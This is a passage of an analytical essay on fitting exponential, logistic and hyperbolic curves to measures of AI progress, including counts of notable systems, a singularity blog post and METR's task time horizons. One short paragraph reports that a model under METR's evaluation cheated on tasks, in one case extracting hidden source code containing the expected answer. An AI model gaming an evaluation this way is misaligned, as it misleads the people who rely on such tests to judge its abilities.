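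This is a smooth version of the cascade of S-curves described earlier, in which new technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals. In work on crashes, m usually lies between 0 and 1, so y stays finite at T while its slope becomes infinite. Jin and colleagues cite a 2003 article on financial markets for the model but don't publish the model's equation or the fitted values of T and m, so it is unknown whether their curve reaches infinity, or when.

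The two curves tie on AIC for the total series, which matters because they have opposite implications. The three-wave curve levels off, while the other has swings that speed up towards a critical date. The three waves have a lower average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but most of that advantage probably comes from the early decades, when totals were so small that a miss of two or three systems was a large percentage.

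### How many parameters each curve had

Jin and colleagues don't state the number of parameters in each curve, but their formulas for reduced χ² and AIC make it possible to calculate it. With n data points and p parameters, the two combine into

AIC = n ln(χ²(n − p)/n) + 2p

With n = 60, the figures in the three-wave row match a model with p = 9 parameters, which means that the starting level a₀ was zero. The figures for the single logistic and the polynomial each match p = 3. Those for the exponential match only p = 1, on this series and on the other three. An exponential normally has two parameters, so either its level or its growth rate was apparently fixed in advance.

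The published figures in the log-periodic rows are inconsistent. For the total series, no whole number of parameters gives the published AIC; five comes closest, with 169.04. With the usual seven, the published χ² would give an AIC of 170.8, about 2 points worse than the three-wave model's, while the log-periodic curve's BIC would be about 2 points better. For academic systems, the published AIC is 156.55, but no number of parameters gives a value above 137. For collaborations, the published figures imply between 58 and 59 parameters for 60 data points. At least one number in each of these rows must be wrong, so the tie on the total series may not be reliable either.

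The missing parameter matters more in the comparison with the exponential. The published three-wave curve is typically within four systems of the data, so its values can replace the data in a rough test of the curves that Jin and colleagues left out. The rows marked "about" come from this test, with errors again measured on the raw totals.

| Curve | Free parameters | AIC | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
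| Three logistic waves | 9 | 169 | ceiling of 1,743 |
| Hyperbola with free exponent | 3 | about 290 | pole around 2040 |
| Exponential with free level and growth rate | 2 | about 370 | doubles every 5.4 years |
| Single logistic | 3 | 371 | levels off |
| Plain hyperbola | 2 | about 430 | pole around 2026 |

An exponential with all its parameters fits about as well as the single logistic, so the claim that the logistic fits better depends on leaving a parameter out of the exponential. A hyperbola with an exponent of about 3 fits far better than either, matching both the slow growth before 2000 and the surge after 2010 with the same number of parameters as the single logistic. The three-wave model still beats the hyperbola by about 120 points. That margin overstates the evidence because the errors in a running total are correlated, but it is large enough that three waves probably remain the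 best in-sample description.

### The forecasts against later counts

The published parameters imply a running total of 771 notable systems at the end of 2023, 962 at the end of 2025 and 1,057 at the end of 2026. The yearly additions, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes each year from Epoch AI's database, provide a clearer test. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* uses a copy of the database from March 2025, and the *AI Index Report 2026* uses one from February 2026.

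| Year | Three waves | Exponential | Hyperbola | Count in March 2025 | Count in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95 | about 100 | about 160 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 115 | about 205 | | 95 |

The three-wave forecast almost exactly matches the latest figures. The exponential forecast is slightly too high for 2024 and about 20% too high for 2025, and the hyperbolic forecast is far too high for both years. The hyperbola had a much better in-sample score than the exponential but produced much worse forecasts.

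The result for 2025 is provisional because Epoch AI revises its counts. The count for 2024 rose from 61 to 98 in eleven months as Epoch AI added models it had missed. The wave seemed to have collapsed in the March 2025 data, but it was exactly on schedule in the data from a year later. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* says that less prominent models can take months to enter the database. If the count for 2025 grew by as much as the count for 2024 did, it would end up near 150, well above the exponential. A revision that large is less likely if Epoch AI now finds models sooner, but the apparent peak in 2023–2025 could still disappear.

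The yearly counts also vary too much for two more values to rule out an exponential. The February 2026 figures show 37 systems in 2018 and 119 in 2023, while the three-wave curve gives 54 and 91. For the ten years from 2014 to 2023, the curve's R² on the yearly counts is about 0.76, compared with the published 0.9996 on the running totals. Some of the difference comes from revisions to the data, but most of it is noise that a running total hides.

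The forecasts for separate sectors did badly:

| Origin of system | Forecast for 2025 | Count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 48 | 87 |
| Industry–academia collaboration | 19 | 5 |
| Academia | 10 | 1 |

Two more systems in the count came from other organisations. The industry curve had its midpoint in late 2022 and a ceiling of about 52 systems a year. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2024) counts a system as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, and Stanford HAI may sort some systems differently. But sorting them differently would not change the total, and the three sector forecasts add up to only 76. The curve for the total did much better than the sector curves fitted to the same record, so some of its success may be luck.

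Running totals, too, can be compared with the multi-logistic curve only if they count notable models. Stanford HAI describes a database of about 900 notable models in March 2025, close to the curve's 866 for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes a larger collection of over 3,500 models, already twice the curve's ceiling, but most of them don't qualify as notable, so this total doesn't show that the multi-logistic model has failed.

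### Papers, graphics chips and internet users

Jin and colleagues checked their result on the running total of AI papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. The series has 16 yearly values, from 2008 to 2023. They fitted a single logistic curve because the series starts when deep learning was beginning to take off. The curve has a ceiling of about 389,000 papers and a midpoint in late 2024, within half a year of the midpoint for AI systems.

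The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both series cover the same boom and stop before the fitted midpoint, so neither contains a peak in yearly output. The ceilings are inconsistent here too. In 2023, the curves for eight fields add up to 90% of the curve for all papers, but their ceilings add up to only 71% of its ceiling.

The fit for one of those fields, computation and language, already looks wrong. This field includes language models. The fitted curve has a midpoint in early 2022 and a ceiling of 34,420 papers. It reaches about 20,400 papers in 2023, leaving only about 14,000 for all later years. It predicts about 3,700 new papers in 2024 and 3,100 in 2025, both fewer than in 2023.

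Stanford HAI counts about 53,000 publications on natural language processing in 2024. That figure includes journals and conferences, and a publication can belong to several topics, so it isn't directly comparable with an arXiv category. About 24% of all AI publications that year appeared in repositories such as arXiv. If the share was the same for language research, repositories received nearly 13,000 papers on it in 2024, about 3.5 times the forecast. Stanford HAI's broader definition explains part of the gap, since its repository count for AI as a whole is also about twice the logistic forecast. The rest suggests that the language curve, which was fitted to data ending a year after ChatGPT came out, flattens too early.

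Jin and colleagues also fitted a logistic and an exponential to the running total of papers that mention "large language model", and the logistic had the higher R². This was close to inevitable, because a logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential. A logistic whose ceiling is fitted to the data can therefore nearly always match an exponential, and usually fits slightly better.

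Jin and colleagues intend their last two series to show limits on the inputs to deep learning. The series cover the average number of transistors in new graphics chips (34 values from 1982 to 2022) and internet use (28 values from 1992 to 2020). Logistic curves for both approach saturation after 2035, and they infer that shortages of computing power and data will become increasingly apparent.

The cited World Bank indicator of internet use is a percentage of the population, so it can't pass 100%. That limit doesn't apply to data, because people who are already online keep producing text, images and video. The transistor curve has a similar weakness, because developers could keep adding chips for a while after each chip stopped improving.

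### Whether a count of systems measures progress

Jin and colleagues measure AI development by the number of notable systems. A count gives every system the same weight, so GPT-4 adds as much to the total as a small image classifier from 2012. If each year's systems were twice as capable as the previous year's, but the number of new systems stayed the same, the running total would rise in a straight line.

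On current figures, fewer notable AI models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that AI capability is accelerating. Several leading models now match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions. The number of notable models released could therefore level off by 2040 even if progress remained rapid, and a surge could simply reflect many laboratories releasing similar models.

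The entry rules also affect the shape of the curve. A system usually becomes notable by beating the best existing results or being unusually expensive, so the standard rises with the field. Epoch AI now counts a model as notable on cost if training it cost more than $1 million or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. As record training runs become more expensive, a fixed training budget eventually falls below the threshold. Such a count may level off even if developers train more AI models every year.

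Epoch AI has also raised its citation threshold, from more than 1,000 in the older *Epoch Database Guide* to more than 5,000 now. This may be one reason the count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the two Stanford HAI reports. A forecast fitted to data selected under the old rule can't be tested cleanly on data selected under the new one.

The rules for choosing systems also differed within the original series. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI chose systems from 2020 onwards more subjectively because recent papers have had little time to collect citations. About 42% of the systems on the three-wave curve in 2023 date from 2020 to 2023, the years with the most influence on the ceiling. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse and based mainly on textbooks and reviews, so the first two waves may partly reflect which early systems later authors wrote about.

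Company decisions affect the count in ways that have little to do with progress. OpenAI had 7 notable models in Stanford HAI's first count for 2024 and 19 in the count for 2025. A company can release one general model a year or a dozen variants, and one language model can replace separate systems for translation, summarising and writing code.

### One pole among five metrics

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026), the blogger Cam Pedersen fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and announces a pole on a Tuesday in 2034. The post is partly a joke, complete with a countdown to the millisecond, but its method is explicit enough to examine. The five measures are:

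- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from an AI model, on a logarithmic scale
- the time between major model releases, inverted so that shorter is better
- the number of arXiv papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant

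Pedersen fits each series with a plain hyperbola plus a constant:

y = k/(T − t) + c

For any chosen pole T, finding the best k and c is an ordinary straight-line fit with 1/(T − t) as the horizontal variable, so he tried many values of T and recorded R² for each. He first looked for one pole that suited all five series, but the error kept shrinking as T moved further away, so the "singularity date" was the latest date the search allowed. This happened because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is practically a straight line over the range of the data, and straight lines fit most of these series better.

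Pedersen then checked each series for a peak in R², meaning a finite T that fits better than earlier or later ones. A series that is really a straight line has no peak, because R² keeps rising as T moves away. Only the count of papers on emergence had a peak. Only dropping that series changes the date, which jumps back to the edge of the search range. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

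This test is a sensible way to reject poles that the data don't support, and it eliminated four of the five. But a peak doesn't establish a hyperbola, because the test's only alternative is a straight line, and any series that curves upwards, including an exponential, can produce a peak.

This happens because a hyperbola fitted to exponential data will match the exponential's rate of steepening, its second derivative divided by its first, near the middle of the series. That rate is 2/(T − t) on Pedersen's hyperbola and the constant growth rate g on an exponential, so the fitted pole falls about 2/g years after the middle. For an exponential that doubles every three and a half years, g is about 0.2, so R² peaks at a false pole about ten years after the middle of the data. The early part of a logistic curve would produce a false pole in the same way.

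The test would have been much stronger with an exponential as the alternative. The free constant c weakens it further, because it lets the hyperbola fit a short series without matching its percentage growth. If the series has more than one value a year, the counts over the previous twelve months overlap, so their errors are correlated and Pedersen's 95% range for the pole is too narrow.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates. The claim about machines depends on his choice of scales, and none of his results for tokens per dollar, MMLU or Copilot is evidence that capability grows linearly. The logarithm of tokens per dollar follows a straight line, so tokens per dollar grow exponentially. MMLU scores were already close to their 100% maximum, as he acknowledges, so they could hardly have accelerated. The Copilot series has only two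 points, which a hyperbola of this form can fit perfectly.

He thinks the current trend must break by 2034, the date of the pole, either because the excitement levels off or because something new happens. Despite the countdown, he doesn't expect infinitely many papers that year, and he describes the result as a singularity in human attention.

A count of papers on one theme is an unreliable measure even of attention, because a fashionable word can spread through a field much faster than the field grows. Stanford HAI finds that AI publications of all kinds rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or roughly 9% a year, with growth of only 6.3% in 2024. Publications on generative AI grew sharply over the same period. The number of papers on emergence can likewise grow faster than exponentially for a while as their share of the total rises, but that share can't exceed 100%.

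## Task length: exponential or hyperbolic?

METR's time horizon measures what each AI model can do, whereas a count of notable systems gives strong and weak models equal weight. METR also publishes its data, and outside statisticians and forum users have fitted their own curves to it, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a skilled person a few seconds, and the longest take 30 hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is an average on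 a logarithmic scale.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + (L/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls with length. When L equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour might succeed on 20% of five-hour tasks. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the same model would succeed on 80% of twelve-minute tasks. This logistic curve describes how a single model performs on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether progress over time is levelling off.

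The 95% range for one model's horizon has typically run from about half the estimate to double it. Much of that error is common to all the models, because a suite with unusually easy hour-long tasks raises every model's horizon. The pace of growth is therefore more certain than any one model's horizon.

### METR's comparison of curves

The first analysis covered 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to the horizons on a logarithmic scale. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% range 166 to 240), and R² was at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis. A hyperbola fitted poorly, as did a straight line through the raw values.

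The rough calculation in the next table shows where the hyperbola fits poorly. The curves all pass exactly through GPT-2 and o3, but they give different horizons for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. METR measured GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes on its first task suite.

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Horizon in March 2023 | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | 6 seconds | less than a day after o3 |
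| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 16 seconds | 40 days after o3 |
| Hyperbola, q = 10 | 3 minutes | 5 years after o3 |
| Exponential | 7 minutes | none |

The plain hyperbola has to stay nearly flat for years and then rise almost vertically. As q grows, the hyperbola approaches the exponential and fits better. METR's comparison is therefore good evidence against a strongly curved hyperbola, but not against one with a large q and a distant pole.

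Kwa and colleagues also considered curves with more parameters. A double exponential can always match an exponential, because it becomes one when its extra parameter is small, and the early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential. They decided that 12 models were too few to justify the extra parameters, and that a plateau was essentially impossible to predict without any sign of levelling off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements, gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve: small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are sound reasons to prefer the exponential as a summary of the data, but they are not evidence that growth will stay exponential.

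### A hyperbola that seemed to win

In August 2025 METR added GPT-5 to its chart. Valentin2026, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, then argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that the horizons followed a hyperbola. The idea came from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities grow as an inverse power of the distance to a critical point and become infinite there. With the exponent q set to 1, the reported squared error was a third of the exponential's, and it fell further as q rose.

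That improvement with rising q should have been a warning that an exponential might fit better still. Valentin2026 limited q to 3 for reasons outside the data. Critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1. He also reasoned that an AI model able to do month-long tasks reliably should be able to do nearly any cognitive task, so the pole should come at most a few months after the horizon reaches a month. These were the resulting dates:

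| q | Pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Another user, gjm, read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The program then compared the two errors as though they came from the same procedure. Refitting each curve both ways gives four errors:

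| Fitted to | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Logarithms | 1.29 | 6.9 |

The original comparison set the hyperbola's 0.209 against the exponential's 1.29, but within each row the exponential fits better. gjm's first comment gave 0.141 for the hyperbola on raw values, which is still worse than the exponential's figure. The second row appears to measure errors on the raw values even though the fits used logarithms, so it isn't a complete test on the logarithmic scale. But the GPT-4 example above also favors the exponential, since a hyperbola with q = 2 puts that model's horizon about twenty times too low.

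Valentin2026 checked the correction, accepted it and added a notice at the top of the post, which now describes the hyperbola as having "so far no experimental confirmation".

The raw fit's weakness is that it mostly describes 2025. gjm's exponential doubles every 137 days. It comes within a few minutes of GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a twentieth of a second, nearly forty times too short. gjm also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical to the exponential but forecast much faster growth. An S-curve had a lower error but an extra parameter, and it forecast much slower growth.

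### Later measurements and their limits

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its suite with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also measured many of the same AI models again:

| AI model | Release | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | 95% range, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
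| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which made growth look faster. The doubling time also depends on where the fit begins:

| Fit begins | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
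|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fit from 2019 on the new suite uses old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The choice of starting date also affects other forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day doubling time because it covers the period in which researchers have been using the leading AI systems. That doubling time means nearly sevenfold growth a year, compared with less than fourfold for the 196-day doubling time.

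Much of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite. Changing the tasks, without adding any new AI models, cut the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days. The longest tasks also have the least reliable lengths, because METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times, and the latest horizons are too high by the same factor, the error adds one doubling to the record. That is one of about thirteen doublings since GPT-2, but one of only six or seven since the end of 2023.

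The earliest point is also uncertain. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, argued that the long-run slope hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The choice affects the curvature more. With GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between the two models would be about 170 days under the half-second estimate and 240 under the three-second one. Growth sped up after 2023 either way, but by much more under the three-second estimate.

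By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the task suite to measure reliably. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In March it corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had raised its estimates of recent horizons by up to a quarter. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the suite no longer has enough of them.

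A second problem appeared in June, when the measured horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks instead of the suite (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR, 2026).

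Leaving out the unreliable values creates a bias of its own. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend. This is reasonable for estimating the past doubling time, but it removes the models that improved fastest. If growth accelerated in 2026, a fit that follows this rule would understate the acceleration.

METR's next update came on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new chart includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks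 that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

The kind of task matters for any forecast based on this series. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the length of research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Even strong evidence of hyperbolic growth on tasks that a program can score would not show that research as a whole follows the same pattern.

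### The predicted poles against later models

Three of Valentin2026's poles have now passed. His table gives each pole and the date on which the horizon reaches a month (167 working hours), which is enough to reconstruct the curves. They can then be used to forecast the horizons of models released after the post. The next table compares the curves with gjm's raw-value exponential.

| AI model | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 | Exponential | METR's measurement |
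|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours (old suite), 5.3 hours (new) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 21 hours | 10 hours | 5.6 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | about 60 hours | about 15 hours | about 7 hours | at least 16 hours |

The hyperbola with q = 3 did surprisingly well, and the exponential that had beaten q = 2 in-sample was much too low by February. Some of the exponential's error comes from the change of task suite, which gave recent models longer horizons. But METR's long-run trend also fell behind the measurements. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, that trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR was already measuring at least 16 hours in the spring.

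This success doesn't establish a pole, because a faster exponential does about as well. An exponential that starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours and doubles every 89 days gives a horizon of about 9 hours in early February and 13 in mid-March, close to the hyperbola's 10 and 15. The two forecasts differ clearly only at task lengths that the suite could not measure.

The plain hyperbola, with q = 1, has failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eighteen days after the curve's pole, and METR measured its horizon at about five hours, well within the suite's range. The case against q = 2 is less direct. Its forecast for February was too high, but by May the suite could no longer distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of a year, so the lack of an infinite measurement that month is not evidence either way.

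For q = 3, the horizon should have reached a month in late July and a working year (2,000 hours) by the end of September. The November update is the best evidence against this curve. A pole on 15 November would have meant that AI models succeeded at least half the time on checkable tasks of any length, and METR would hardly have called the trend exponential five days later. The failed evaluation designs are weaker evidence, because the original suite had no tasks of that kind.

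None of this refutes hyperbolas with a larger q. The pole for q = 5 is still a year away, and q = 5 fit the 2025 data better than q = 3 did. Someone who lets both the pole and the exponent vary can keep fitting a hyperbola to new data for a long time, but the curve will become more and more like an exponential.

### Three explanations for a shrinking doubling time

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days are averages over three overlapping periods, so they could be shrinking because growth is hyperbolic or because exponential growth sped up once, which would not produce a pole. If the horizon had doubled every 270 days until the start of 2024 and every 89 days from then until late 2025, exponentials fitted to evenly spaced points since 2019, 2023 and 2024 would have doubling times of about 195, 109 and 89 days. The first and last match METR's figures, and the middle one is within METR's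 95% range of 107 to 161 days.

A change around then has a plausible cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train models for long series of actions. They thought this more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it, but noted that the gains could be a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from 2026, estimates that growth rose from roughly threefold to tenfold a year. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

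If the doubling time is instead shrinking continuously, it could be falling linearly to zero, as on a hyperbola, or by a constant percentage each year, as on a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Telling these apart requires at least three accurate doubling times from separate periods, but METR's three estimates share most of their data.

These doubling times barely constrain when the doubling time would reach zero, as a crude extrapolation shows. If each figure is taken as the doubling time at the middle of its period, the doubling time was 196 days in mid-2022, 131 in mid-2024 and 89 at the end of 2024. A straight line through the first two reaches zero in mid-2028, and one through the last two in early 2026, which has already passed. A hyperbola requires all three to lie on one straight line. They don't, but the error in each is large enough that this isn't strong evidence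 against a hyperbola.

The candidates also include curves that slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same horizons.

### Item response models

METR's method assumes that human working time fully describes a task's difficulty. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for scoring exams, drops that assumption. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the standard two-parameter model, the chance of success is

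p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. METR's curve has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of human time as b and gives each AI model its own slope.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, applied a Bayesian version to METR's task results. In this version, a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then fitted four trends in ability over time. A straight-line trend in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, because each added unit of ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

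| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | superexponential as fitted | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
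| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

(One forecasting model treats 125 years as the horizon at which AI could automate coding.)

The four trends, an exponential, two accelerating curves and a plateau, fit almost equally well, with leave-one-out cross-validation scores that differ by at most about 6 points. The test is easy, since a model's other results already reveal most of its ability, but it shows that the choice between the trends has to rest mainly on prior beliefs.

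None of the four has a pole, a finite date at which the curve becomes infinite. Moss also fitted a curve that does have one, but the estimate of its date barely moved from the range assumed before seeing the data. This is probably the most direct result on the hyperbola in any analysis of the series. The data neither support nor exclude a pole, so any date from such a fit mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

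Kwa replied that the older models would count against some of the curves, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss added the older data and found even smaller differences, of about 3 points. The longer record has a visible kink that none of the smooth trends describes well, which gives some support to a one-off change of pace, though Moss did not fit a trend with a break.

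Estimates of the horizon at an 80% success rate also differed. When tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For a randomly chosen task, Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, while METR put it at about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model but found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects the level of the trend more than its shape, but using the lower figures delays a one-month horizon by 20 months on the linear trend and 11 months on the quadratic one.

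### When length stops measuring difficulty

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian looked more closely at the link between task length and difficulty, using results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the assumed straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans with a flexible curve that can only rise. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and followed the straight line closely for shorter and longer tasks.

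A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with only a small gain in ability, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain. The new curves also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the version of METR's method used for comparison, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation.

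This did not undermine the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability directly and found that, with a suitable choice of units, it matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in the trend.

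They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in step with the logarithm of task length beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. If it flattens again, time horizons will rise sharply while ability grows at its usual pace, and a forecaster could easily mistake the jump for hyperbolic growth.

In one case the result is exactly a hyperbola. Suppose the difficulty of a task of length L approaches a limit F as tasks get longer, according to F − cL^(−1/q), and ability rises at a steady rate g until it reaches F at date T. At date t, ability is F − g(T − t). The horizon H is the length at which difficulty equals ability, so

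cH^(−1/q) = g(T − t), which gives H = (c/g)^q/(T − t)^q

The task horizon goes to infinity at T, even though ability never accelerates. T is only the date from which extra length no longer makes a task too hard. On METR's tasks, difficulty is still rising at the longest lengths, so there is no sign yet of a limit on difficulty.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

Kwa and colleagues give a separate argument for a pole, without relying on any fitted curve. If developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can complete every task human experts can, however long, at least half the time, its 50% time horizon will be infinite by definition. An exponential is finite at every date, so the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially, with a pole at the date the AGI is built.

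The argument is valid, but it assumes that such a system will arrive. It also doesn't determine the horizon's path before then. The horizon could follow a hyperbola for years, or grow exponentially until shortly before the AGI and then jump. A forecaster who accepts the argument may still be right to use an exponential for the next two years.

The definition is also more demanding than it sounds, because an AI model could match most experts while its horizon was still finite. When METR applied its method to the people it had paid to attempt the tasks, their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on tasks they might have failed. Even so, an individual expert does not have an infinite horizon when measured this way.

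In his note for METR, Kwa calls the argument a good reason to expect superexponential growth eventually, but says there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

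## Task length: has the curve begun to bend?

METR's horizons up to late 2025 also fit a curve that was already slowing down. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania made this case in February 2026 in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, where they fitted two models to METR's data. One is a single logistic curve that passed its midpoint in June 2025. The other multiplies a logistic curve for the underlying language model by a second one for its ability to reason, and it levels off after the middle of 2026. Results from later AI models clearly test the single curve but only partly test the product.

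### A midpoint in June 2025

The data cover 15 frontier models on METR's old task suite, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. The single curve is

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the width and the midpoint. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising the squared error in the raw horizons, which put the midpoint at 6 June 2025. They contrast this with METR's finding that a logistic curve would have its midpoint far in the future.

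Much of this result comes from fitting on the raw scale, where the five models from 2025 dominate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists their old-suite horizons as 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, all within 16 minutes of a straight line between the first and the last. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, so it can fit these points closely.

The ceiling is twice the curve's value at the midpoint, which falls in early June 2025. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at the midpoint and the ceiling is about 200 minutes. Keeping the published midpoint and fitting the curve to the horizons of eight of the 15 models gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

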